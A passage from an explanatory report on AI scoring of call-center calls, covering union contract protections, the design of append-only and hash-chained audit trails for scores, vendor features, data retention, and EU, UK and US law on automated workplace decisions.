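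Dencik's interviews make that alternative more plausible. Her team found that workers tended to "see through" the technology and blame their targets, company culture and individual managers. One worker in Greece said of the pressure, "It's the supervisor . . . it's not from a computer." The interviews took place in 2022 and early 2023, before language models were widely used to score calls, and many of the BT workers belonged to a union. Still, if scoring feels unfair because of a bad relationship with a supervisor, an appeal to that same supervisor won't change much.

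Procedural fairness is the idea that people judge how a company reached a decision as well as the decision itself. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, Equitable Growth, 2026) reports a related survey from early 2025, which asked 1,634 American union members what their contracts required of employers that use automated monitoring. Members who reported a right to dispute decisions were more likely to say that they understood how the tools affected their jobs, but no more likely to say that they had meaningful input into how the technology was used. Members who reported a right to correct the data were more likely to report both understanding and input.

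These are correlations too, and they rest on what members believed was in their contracts. The result about disputes still makes sense, because an agent who appeals learns how the scorer works and may win back her 25 points, but has no influence over which criteria are on the form or how much they count. The British representatives had a similar complaint, because their employers often consulted them only after deciding to adopt the software.

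### Union agreements

Unions can negotiate over those earlier decisions. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 38 percent of union members reported at least one contract clause on automated monitoring, while 42 percent didn't know whether they had one. The most common clause, which 23 percent reported, required the employer to notify workers. Between 12 and 18 percent reported a right to dispute decisions. Equitable Growth found that 34.8 percent of participants from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), the main American union for telecom workers, had such a clause, but only 56 CWA members took part.

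Some agreements go further than an appeal and limit what the employer can do with a score. At some call centers, the CWA has won guarantees that managers will record calls only for training, not for evaluation or discipline, according to Portside's *‘Constantly Monitored’*. At Deutsche Telekom in Germany, the works council, a committee through which employees negotiate with management, won a ban on using digital monitoring data to discipline or dismiss individuals. The company can gather performance data only for groups of at least five. The false fail on the lost-card call would do little harm under such terms, because there would be no individual score.

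The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, argues in the same article that analytics allow targeted coaching. A manager who sees only group results can't tell which of five agents needs help with fee disclosures. The CWA's training-only clauses still allow targeted coaching, but they rely on managers to disregard what they have seen when deciding promotions.

A milder approach is to require more evidence before the company punishes anyone. *July 2026 Lunch and Learn Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026), from AFSCME, an American union of public employees, includes sample contract wording that requires independent verification of any automated inference and forbids using it as the sole basis for discipline. On the lost-card call, the bank would have had to listen to the recording before issuing a warning, whether or not the agent appealed. This helps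 agents who are afraid to complain, because the employer has to do the checking.

Union contracts also change who makes the final decision. CWA's *It’s in Your Contract* describes its AI clauses as binding because the union can file grievances and take them to arbitration, where an outsider decides. The products from Amazon, Dialpad and Kore.ai all leave the final decision to someone in the company. Nearly 90 percent of the American workforce has no union representation, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), so most workers have no alternative to an internal decision.

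Even a good appeal process can't protect an agent when a company uses accurate scores selectively. O'Brady told Isaacs that managers who want to get rid of someone, perhaps for complaining or taking a lot of leave, can now search transcripts for all of that person's errors. Even top performers make mistakes, so managers could find such evidence against anyone. Each error is real, so an appeal against any single score would fail. O'Brady says arbitrators often don't see such evidence as targeted. To show that it is, the agent or her union would need to know how many colleagues went unpunished for the same errors, and only the company has those records.

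## What an audit trail must record

An audit trail is a lasting record of how a score was produced and what people did with it. A good one lets someone who wasn't involved find out, months later, what the software scored, which system did the scoring and under which criteria, who saw the score, who changed it and why, and what happened next. If an agent suspects that her manager has singled her out, the trail can show how the company treated colleagues who made the same mistakes.

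Suppose the agent on the lost-card call applies for a promotion a year later, and the panel finds a written warning in her file. Her supervisor has left, and the bank has changed its scoring model. The panel needs a record of both the original score of 75, to see why she was warned, and the corrected score of 100, to see that the original was wrong.

### The fields

| Group | What to keep | What it answers |
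|---|---|---|
| Input | Recording, transcript and its version, details the software removed | What did the software score? |
| Scorer | Model and version, full prompt, settings, scorecard version | Which system scored it, and under which criteria? |
| Output | Answers, evidence quotes, reasoning, confidence, total | What did the system conclude? |
| Human actions | Views, appeals, overrides and reasons, with times and roles | Who saw it, who changed it and why? |
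| Consequences | Reports, pay periods, warnings and coaching notes that used the score | What followed? |

The audit trail must record which version of the transcript the scorer used, because one call can have several, such as the original and a copy without personal details. According to AWS's programming reference page *describe-contact-evaluation*, Amazon's product can record which of these two the scorer used for each answer. It can also store the AI's justification and the transcript passages behind it, with their start times in milliseconds.

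The record should also state where each answer came from. Genesys' *Agent auto complete form type* describes scorecards that the software fills in and submits without human review, with "Virtual Supervisor" listed as the evaluator. Managers have to set a default answer for every question in case the automation can't answer it. If the default for the fee criterion is "yes", a "yes" could mean that the model found a disclosure or that it couldn't answer. A company that doesn't record the difference will count defaults as the model's judgments when it calculates accuracy.

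An audit trail should record who viewed a conversation, because views can show whether anyone checked a score before acting on it. NICE's *Activity Audit Report* describes a log of who viewed or played a conversation and when. The log may be of limited use for old disputes, since NICE warns of errors when the report covers more than the last seven days.

A company should also record whether a person has approved a score. GoTo, another vendor, acknowledges that its dashboards used to include unwanted evaluations and that users couldn't see which ones a person had reviewed. Supervisors can now approve or discard an evaluation, and the software shows who did so.

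Consequences are the hardest part to record because they happen in other systems. The scoring software has no record that payroll used a score unless payroll reports it. One solution is to store the identifier and version of the score with every bonus calculation and warning that relied on it. When someone corrects the score, the company can then search for that identifier and find everything else it has to correct.

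### The record of the lost-card call

This is an invented record for the lost-card call. Times are in UTC, so the clock change at the end of March doesn't affect them.

| No. | Time | Who or what | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 March, 10:02 | Phone system | Recorded the call as R1 |
| 2 | 24 March, 10:10 | Speech recognition, version 5.1 | Produced transcript T1, with low confidence in "well found" at 4:12 |
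| 3 | 24 March, 10:10 | Redaction program, version 2.3 | Replaced the customer's name, date of birth and security word, producing T2 |
| 4 | 24 March, 10:11 | Automated scorer: model version 8, prompt version 12, temperature 0, scorecard version 4 | Read T2. Fee: "no", confidence 0.62, quote "that's well found for the courier" at 4:12, reason "no amount before the customer agreed". Other criteria: "yes". Total 75, fail |
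| 5 | 27 March, 15:40 | Supervisor | Opened the score |
| 6 | 27 March, 15:52 | Supervisor | Issued a written warning based on entry 4 |
| 7 | 1 April, 02:00 | Payroll system | Used a March average of 89.9 and paid no bonus |
| 8 | 2 April, 12:15 | Agent | Opened the score and played R1 from 4:05 to 4:20 |
| 9 | 2 April, 12:24 | Agent | Appealed the fee answer: "I say 'twelve pounds' here" |
| 10 | 7 April, 09:30 | Reviewer from the quality team | Played all of R1 with the scorer's answer hidden, and answered "yes" |
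| 11 | 7 April, 09:41 | Same reviewer | Changed the fee answer from "no" to "yes". Cause: misheard words. New total 100, pass |
| 12 | 7 April, 09:41 | Dashboard | Raised the March average to 93.0 and the agent's rank from 6th to 3rd |
| 13 | 8 April, 11:05 | Human-resources manager | Withdrew the warning in entry 6 |
| 14 | 8 April, 11:20 | Payroll system | Added the March bonus to April's pay |

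The full version of entry 4 would include the complete prompt, plus a quote, a reason and a confidence level for each of the other four criteria.

With this record, the promotion panel can see that the warning was based on a transcription error and that the bank withdrew it. The panel can also see that the supervisor issued the warning 12 minutes after opening the score, with no log entry for playing the recording in between. The agent may never have known this.

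### Adding entries instead of overwriting them

The reviewer's correction in entry 11 leaves entry 4 as it was. If the software had replaced the "no" with a "yes", the warning would seem to have no basis, and the scorer would seem to have been right about the fee. An audit trail should therefore be append-only, meaning people and software can add entries but can't change or remove old ones. Anyone who makes a mistake in the log corrects it with another entry.

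Storing only the latest state also hides who did what. Genesys' product replaces the evaluator's name on a score with that of whoever submitted the newest version, according to the company's *View a completed evaluation*. If a supervisor rescores a call that a colleague scored, a reader has to open the earlier version to find the colleague's name.

An audit trail should record the AI's original answer alongside the human one. AWS's *Amazon Connect 中的客服人員評估表單輸出*, the Chinese edition of its guide to exported evaluations, lists a field for the automation's suggested value and a label for whether the final answer is the system's or an override. *Human vs AI completed evaluation*, a help page for another product, explains that when a person changes the AI's answer, an icon disappears but the software keeps the original.

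Companies sometimes need to take a score out of use, for example because the call belonged to another agent. Some products let them delete the score, but marking it as void is safer. Symbee's *Reviewing and Updating Evaluations* describes software in which a reviewer can void an evaluation. Nobody can update it after that, but later readers can still see that it existed.

An audit trail should record which version of a score the agent acknowledged. NICE's *Edit Evaluation* says that evaluators can edit an evaluation after the agent has acknowledged it, and that the agent doesn't have to acknowledge it again. The edited evaluation is labelled "Updated" and the agent can view the changes, but her acknowledgement shows only that she saw the old score. NICE's *Evaluations Details* says that the software records when it acknowledged a score automatically because the agent hadn't, which helps in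 a dispute about whether she knew of the score.

### Detecting changes to the log

Someone with access to the database can change entries even if a rule forbids it, but chained hashes make such changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text of any length. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different one. With a good method, nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same hash.

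In a chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, \text{entry}_n)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of text. With invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer), it works like this:

1. The software joins entry 4 to the hash of entry 3 and gets *a91c*.
2. It joins entry 5 to *a91c* and gets *3f07*. Every later hash depends on this one in the same way.
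3. Someone later changes the confidence in entry 4 from 0.62 to 0.92. An auditor recalculates the hash of entry 4 and gets *d2e8* instead of *a91c*, so the change is obvious.

If the person also replaces *a91c* with *d2e8*, the hash of entry 5 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. However, someone who controls the whole database can recalculate every hash after the change. They can also delete the last few entries, which leaves a shorter chain with no errors. To prevent this, the company has to regularly send the latest hash to someone outside that person's control, such as an external auditor or the works council. The latest hash in a rewritten log would then differ from the one the auditor holds.

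Hashes can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If a supervisor records "listened to the call" without having done so, the chain preserves the false entry. Entries that the software creates automatically, such as those for opening and playing a recording, are better evidence than entries people type.

### Who can change what

Chained hashes work best if the people who change scores cannot alter the log. A reviewer needs permission to override an answer, but not to edit the entry that records the override. The person who maintains the log needs permission to export entries and delete them when their retention period ends, but not to change scores. If a company is too small to separate these jobs, sending the hashes outside the company matters even more.

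Amazon's product has separate permissions to view, create, edit and delete evaluations, according to AWS's *Assign security profile permissions for performance evaluations and coaching*. The delete permission covers submitted evaluations as well as drafts, and the standard administrator profile includes all four permissions by default. A company that wants a reliable history should let almost nobody delete submitted evaluations and should check its list of administrators.

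Agents need access too. The Amazon permission that lets agents see their evaluations doesn't cover those under review, so an agent who has appealed may be unable to open the score while a manager considers it. She should save a copy before appealing.

### Why the company can't recreate the answer later

An audit trail must store the model's output as well as the prompt. Discarding the output would save space, but running the prompt again may not reproduce the original answers. At the average rate of random variation in Observe.AI's fairness study, 3.8 percent, rerunning a month of 800 ten-criterion scorecards for one agent would change about 304 of the 8,000 answers, and nobody could tell from the new answers which ones had changed.

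The model that produced a score may also no longer be available, because vendors retire old models and a company that uses them over the internet has no copy of its own. Even before a model is retired, its name may refer to whichever version is newest, so the same name can mean different software in March and June. The log should therefore record the exact version.

The log should contain the exact prompt the software sent to the model, including any instructions the vendor added. Genesys builds the prompt automatically from the name of the question group, the question, the allowed answers and the help text, and updates it even when a manager only reorders or deletes questions. Saving only the wording of the fee criterion therefore doesn't preserve the full prompt.

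A company can reduce the storage by saving each version of a prompt, scorecard or set of instructions once and referring to it by number. In Microsoft's contact-center software, every edit to the scoring criteria creates a new version, and supervisors can go back to an older one, according to *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026). Version 3 could then be in force in January and again in May, with version 4 in between. Each score should therefore be stored with the version number of its criteria, so that nobody has to work it out from the date.

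Reruns are still useful for finding the cause of an error, for example after the bank has corrected a transcript. The bank should log each rerun separately, because it produces a new answer rather than recovering the old one.

### What Amazon, Genesys and NICE keep

All three products have a history of changes, but the histories differ.

| | Amazon | Genesys | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reader sees after a change | Who submitted the evaluation, who resubmitted it and what they changed | Earlier versions, each marked "Retracted", and the number of disputes | The sequence of events, with the reason for each edit |
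| A notable limit | The announcement doesn't mention a field for reasons | Ten revisions at most | The history is visible only to users with permission |

Amazon recorded these changes in the customer's own storage before it began showing them on screen. AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now provides an audit trail for changes* (2024) presents the on-screen version as a tool for internal audits and for making evaluators more consistent. Until then, a manager who wanted to know what a colleague had changed had to find someone who could read the exported files.

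Genesys keeps the earlier version of an evaluation when a dispute changes the score, or when an evaluator rescores the call and the scorecard allows revisions. Keeping complete versions makes it easy to compare an old score with a new one. The limit of ten revisions is plenty for a single appeal, but a company that rescored old calls with each new version of its scorer could reach it.

NICE's reasons are valuable because a change doesn't always mean the old score was wrong. One of the company's examples is a change in internal policy. If a bank decides in April that agents no longer have to disclose courier fees, and changes March's scores to match, it can't use those changes to judge the scorer's accuracy. The reason should be chosen from a fixed list, with room for a comment, because thousands of free-text reasons are hard to count.

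Amazon's announcement and the Genesys and NICE help pages on these histories don't mention the model version or the prompt behind an automated answer. The products may store them anyway. Pulumi (2026), which makes tools for configuring cloud software, lists a setting on Amazon's scorecards that specifies which AI model version to use, but AWS's own reference page for the scorecards, *EvaluationForm*, doesn't list it. Kore.ai's *AI-Assisted Manual Audit* does describe a tab that records the request and response data when generative AI scores a criterion.

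A buyer can test a vendor's audit trail with one disputed score. The vendor should be able to show the exact prompt, model version and original output behind that score, both before and after someone overrides it.

### How long to keep it

Deleting a recording early can leave a score that nobody can check. Genesys keeps evaluations until the customer's contract ends but audit events for only 365 days, according to its *Data retention periods and export functionality by feature*. Customers decide how long to keep recordings, and deleting a recording also deletes its transcript, according to Genesys' *Retention period for analytics data and recording*. If a company deletes recordings after 90 days, an agent's score is still on file on day 91, but she can no longer use the recording or transcript to dispute it.

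Keeping everything for years is also a poor option, because it puts customers and agents at risk. In the recordings, customers discuss their finances, their illnesses and, at a company such as Co-op Legal Services, their grief. A thief could get hold of these conversations, and a manager looking for a reason to dismiss an agent could search through years of her work.

Most of this conflict disappears if the company keeps different things for different periods, within whatever limits the law sets. These periods are illustrative:

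| What | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of an ordinary call | 90 days | Allows 30 days to appeal, 30 to decide and 30 to correct pay |
| Recording behind a warning or a pay cut | As long as the warning counts or a dispute is open | The agent may need it to defend herself |
| Answers, reasons and changes, without transcript passages | Three years | Covers later disputes about pay or promotion |
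| Counts by criterion and model version, without names | Indefinitely | Shows long-term trends |

A short clip of the disputed moment is enough to check a "yes", but nobody can check a "no" without the whole call. The company therefore has to keep the full recording for as long as it holds a fail based on a "no" against the agent. If it deletes the recording sooner, it should stop relying on the score at the same time.

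Deletion can also conflict with the chain of hashes, because removing a transcript passage from an entry changes the entry's hash. The company can avoid this by storing the passage elsewhere and putting only its hash in the log, so that deleting the passage leaves the chain intact. Someone could still work out a short text, such as a date of birth, from its hash by trying every possible value. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to the text before calculating the hash, and delete the number along with the text.

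Some vendors offer anonymization as an alternative to deletion. NICE's customers can set a time after which the software anonymizes their data, according to NICE's *Technical Security Architecture (TSA) Data Processing and Storage*. Anonymized records are suitable for statistics, but an agent can't use a record in an appeal if it no longer identifies her. Records should therefore be neither deleted nor anonymized while an appeal is open.

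### Changing vendors

A company can lose its whole audit trail when it ends its contract with a vendor. NICE can clear a customer's data at that point, and Genesys deletes all customer data for Multicloud CX, an older product line, after a 30-day grace period. If an agent disputes a warning two months later, the evidence could already have been deleted.

The company should export and test the trail well before the contract ends. A good test is to have someone reconstruct ten overridden scores from the exported files alone. A PDF of the final scorecard will fail because it leaves out the earlier answers. Files full of internal identifiers can also fail. AWS's sample export, for example, identifies the agent by a long string of letters and digits, so the company also needs the list that links these strings to people.

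Copies made during the contract go out of date. In the discussion under Genesys' *Now available* (2026), a customer, Benjamin Wyatt, complained that he can't search for evaluations by last-modified date. His organization copies its evaluations to a separate database for reporting and sometimes rescores them long after their release. To find those changes, it has to go through every evaluation in a wide range of dates. A Genesys product manager replied that the company had no immediate plans to address this but that he would look into it.

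### Statistics from the log

The most useful figure from the log is the override rate, the share of reviewed answers that a person changed. If the scorer answers the fee question on 8,000 calls, and reviewers check 200 of those answers and change 20, the override rate is 10 percent. Dividing by all 8,000 answers would wrongly give 0.25 percent, making the scorer look 40 times better than the evidence suggests.

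Breaking the rate down can show where a problem lies, but each breakdown has more than one possible explanation.

| Override rate is high for | It may mean | But it could also mean |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion | The instructions are unclear | The company changed its policy |
| One reviewer | The reviewer listens carefully | The reviewer is lenient, or gets harder calls |
| One group of agents | The software mishears them | They appeal more often |
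| One model version | The new version is worse | It scored different calls, or reviewers looked at different answers |

Reviews of randomly chosen calls rule out several of these alternatives, so the log should record the reason for each score review. The company should keep labels for sensitive characteristics, such as disability, outside the log and show analysts only group totals.

Genesys reports the opposite figure, the agreement rate, for each question. In its worked example, the final answer matched the AI's in eight of ten cases on one question and five of ten on another. With so few cases, the true rates could be anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent for the first question and 24 to 76 percent for the second, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Genesys also deletes a question's accuracy history after 30 days without activity, so a company that wants to track a rarely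 used question has to save the figures itself.

The value of a reviewer's agreement with the AI scorer also depends on how carefully they reviewed the calls. A company can use the log to compare each reviewer's override rate with how much of the recording they played. If a reviewer changes 1 percent of answers after listening to whole calls, the scorer may be good, but if they played only ten seconds of each call, they probably aren't checking it. The company can also use these entries to calculate what share of warnings a supervisor issued without playing the recording.

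A log that includes consequences can also help an agent who believes that her manager punishes people selectively. Suppose that 60 agents failed the fee criterion in one month, reviewers confirmed every fail, and four agents got written warnings. Six of the 60 had recently complained about their manager, and three of those six were among the four warned. A random choice of four agents would include at least three of the six only about once in 450 times. This gives the union good grounds to ask why the other 56 agents got no warning, though it doesn't prove retaliation, because those three may have failed more often or more seriously than the others. The company can provide the counts without naming any agents.

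## What the law requires

Companies can mostly decide how to run reviews and appeals, but the law sets limits, which are strictest in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the decisions that software may make about people, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI that employers use on their staff. Britain has its own version of the GDPR, which Parliament amended in 2025, but no AI-specific law. The United States has no national equivalent of the GDPR or the AI Act, so an American agent's rights depend mostly on the state.

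| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| EU ban on inferring workers' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
| California civil-rights rules on automated systems | 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | 1 January 2026 |
| Amended UK rules on automated decisions | 5 February 2026 |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 |
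| EU duties for high-risk AI at work | 2 December 2027 |

### Which scorers the AI Act covers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those used to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that systematically evaluates workers is high-risk even if its scores never affect pay or hours, and "performance" includes the quality of the work. These criteria cover almost any automated scorer whose results reach a manager.

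The classification depends on what the system is for, so adding a human reviewer doesn't change it. The Act exempts listed systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but the Commission doesn't regard scoring as such a task. The exemption also never applies to profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including, according to the Commission, their performance at work. A vendor can't avoid the rules by splitting its software into parts, because the Commission treats transcription and scoring as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an agent.

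The draft excludes two uses from the high-risk class. The first is feedback that only the worker sees, provided its design doesn't push people to produce more. The second is software a company uses only to meet an outside legal obligation. A bank could therefore check calls for disclosures its regulator requires, but the exception would end once the results counted toward an agent's evaluation.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains. But regulators will start from the Commission's reading, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

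The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A single sale by that date puts the whole type and model on the market, so a company could still buy an exempt scorer in 2028.

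Vendors of scoring software often replace the underlying language model or rewrite its instructions, and no court has ruled on whether that is a significant design change. An update that changes which agents receive failing scores would be hard to call minor. A buyer's contract should state whether the vendor considers the scorer exempt and which updates would end the exemption.

### When a score counts as a decision

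Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that an employee is free to refuse. An employer would also struggle to show that a fully automated decision was necessary for the contract if a manager could have made it.

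A call score may count as an automated decision even if a manager or the payroll department acts on it later. The Court of Justice considered a similar question in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no remedy, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender couldn't have explained the score.

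Suppose the bank in the lost-card example were in the EU. The supervisor opened the score, issued a written warning 12 minutes later and never played the recording. That looks like drawing strongly on a score, but lawyers disagree about whether the ruling covers this case. On a narrow reading, the court was closing a gap that arises when one company produces the score and another acts on it, so the ruling doesn't apply when one employer does both. On a broad reading, the test is how much the decision depends on the score, whoever produced it. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the broad view on the day of the judgment and said the judgment also mattered for AI that sorts job applications. The Court of Justice hasn't ruled on quality scores at work.

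The effect must also be significant. Dismissal clearly qualifies, while a single coaching session probably doesn't. Effects on pay fall between the two, but in 2021 an Amsterdam court found that the taxi platform Ola's automated deductions from drivers' earnings were significant enough. British call-center workers can lose up to 40 percent of their variable pay over sentiment scores, which would be a stronger case than losing a small prize.

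### The ban on inferring emotions

The AI Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Digital Omnibus didn't postpone this ban. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A call center breaks the ban on AI emotion recognition in the workplace if it uses webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions, such as anger, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the example in *Prohibited practices*. The ban also applies from recruitment to dismissal and covers virtual workplaces, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, so it protects agents who work from home.

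The Commission limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behavior, such as their voice or face. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists inferring emotions from written text as still legal. However, the way someone types counts as biometric data, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025). A company may therefore look for signs of irritation in the words of an agent's chat messages, but not in the agent's typing rhythm.

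Phone calls are harder to classify because a scorer that reads only the transcript is analysing text that came from a voice. On the Commission's reading, such a scorer probably falls outside the ban as long as it doesn't use pitch, loudness or pace. The Commission limits the ban to biometric data based on the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system. The article containing the ban doesn't mention biometric data, so a court could decide that the ban is broader. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) uses sentiment analysis of sales calls as a case study and predicts that such nuances will cause difficulties in practice.

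Software may also record that someone raised their voice, as long as it doesn't use this to infer an emotion. "The agent interrupted the customer four times" is therefore a legally safer criterion than "the agent sounded impatient".

The ban doesn't cover customers' emotions, but the Commission's draft classes software that infers them from the voice as high-risk. If a company used such software to lower an agent's score because her customers sounded angry, the scoring would be high-risk. The ban wouldn't obviously apply, since the software never judged the agent's own feelings. No court has considered such a case.

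Coaching is an exception. Companies may use emotion tools for personal training if they don't share the results with human-resources staff, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. A company would have difficulty relying on this exception if a supervisor who sees the results also decides on promotions.

### Telling workers

From December 2027, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system on them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the Act's duties for companies that use such systems. The Act doesn't give those representatives a veto. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act lets countries and collective agreements give workers more protection. German works councils, for instance, already have a say over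 technology that can monitor employees.

The GDPR already requires employers to tell people why they use their data, on what legal basis and for how long. In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority, the NAIH, fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then about €670,000, over a call-scoring system that failed to meet these requirements. The software searched recorded customer-service calls for keywords and assessed speakers' emotional state. The bank used the results to choose which dissatisfied customers to call back, to check quality and to make its staff more efficient.

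The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality control and the prevention of complaints, but it didn't explain the voice analysis. The bank relied on its legitimate interests, a legal basis that requires a company to weigh its needs against those of the people affected. According to the NAIH, the bank had shown only that the analysis was useful to itself. It had also failed to separate its different purposes and had given callers no real chance to object. Its impact assessment had identified the processing as high-risk but offered no substantial solution. The NAIH concluded that only freely given, informed consent could justify analyzing callers' emotions in this way.

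The decision mainly concerned customers, and regulators in other countries don't have to follow it. It is still a useful warning to employers, because an agent who is told only that "calls may be recorded for quality purposes" doesn't learn that software scores her, by what criteria or with what consequences. The bank's risk assessment didn't help its case, because the bank hadn't acted on the findings.

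Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells employers in its 2023 monitoring guidance to make workers aware of the nature and extent of monitoring and the reasons for it. Illinois employers must notify employees when using AI for decisions about discipline, discharge, promotion or the terms of employment. New York employers that monitor employees' phone calls or internet use must give them written notice on hiring, whether or not the monitoring involves AI.

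### Explaining a score

If a decision falls under Article 22, the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, but it might be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result.

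A company that wants to withhold a trade secret from someone who asks for an explanation must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An employer therefore can't refuse to explain a score just because its vendor's prompt is confidential.

For the failed fee criterion, the bank could satisfy much of this by showing the agent the rule, the evidence quote and what would have earned a pass. It is harder to show what was "actually applied", because the reason a language model writes may not be what produced its answer. A company that presents the model's text as the true cause is claiming more than it knows. It would be safer to call the text the scorer's stated reason, and to add a test of whether the answer changes when "well found" is replaced with "twelve pounds". No court has ruled on whether a reason generated by a language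 model meets the standard.

The AI Act adds another right to an explanation, which applies even if the decision wasn't solely automated. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, an employer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision if it based the decision on a high-risk system's output, the effects are significant, and the person considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An agent dismissed by a manager who had listened to the calls could therefore use Article 86 even if Article 22 didn't apply.

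How strongly a decision must depend on the AI's output is still open to argument. Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" the output, while the Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 171*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. The article also applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, therefore questions how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR but argues that the article can still be useful.

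The start date of the Article 86 right is also unclear. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025), which predates the Omnibus, gave it as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk chapter but not Article 86, so formally the right already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems don't apply until December 2027. An employer could also argue that its scorer is exempt because it was already on the market. An agent can invoke Article 86 now, but she would be wise to base her request on the GDPR as well.

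She can also ask for her data without proving that there was an automated decision. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled in the Nowak case that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. A scorecard about a named agent is very similar, so she should be able to get a copy and have factual errors corrected. The right to correction works well for a misheard fee or a colleague's call recorded as hers, but much less well for a judgment that she lacked empathy.

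### Human review that counts

An employer that wants to stay outside Article 22 has to involve a person in the decision. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, that person must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

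The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind the decisions. Co-op Legal Services says that its software only assists managers. In the EU, that statement would face the same kind of test, and the result would depend on what managers do with the scores.

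Unlike the EU, Britain now generally allows companies to make significant decisions by software alone, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health information. Companies must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can further define meaningful human involvement by regulation. In AI guidance that predates the Act, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the software's recommendation, consider other factors and be able to go against it.

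California's privacy rules, which apply to larger businesses, define human involvement in the most detail. A human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the rules treat the technology as having replaced human decision-making. From January 2027, an employer that uses technology in this way to decide on bonuses, promotions or dismissals must give workers advance notice, explain the logic and outcome on request, and usually let them opt out. The employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if workers can appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

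The AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, even if people make all the decisions. Overseers need competence, training, authority and support, and the system's design must help them stay aware of the well-documented tendency to rely too much on its output. None of these laws sets a minimum review time or requires a company to measure how often reviewers catch errors, so an employer could appoint a trained overseer and still leave almost every wrong score uncorrected.

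Whether a decision counts as automated also depends on when a person reviews the score. In the lost-card example, the reviewer corrected the score on 7 April, but payroll had already refused the bonus on 1 April without anyone's input. A later appeal is one of the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions, but it doesn't make the original refusal a human decision. For that refusal to count as one, a manager would have had to examine the score before payroll used it.

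### Keeping records

Under the AI Act, employers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short if scores affect annual promotions. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. The GDPR, however, forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it. It sets no fixed period, so companies must be able to justify the one they choose.

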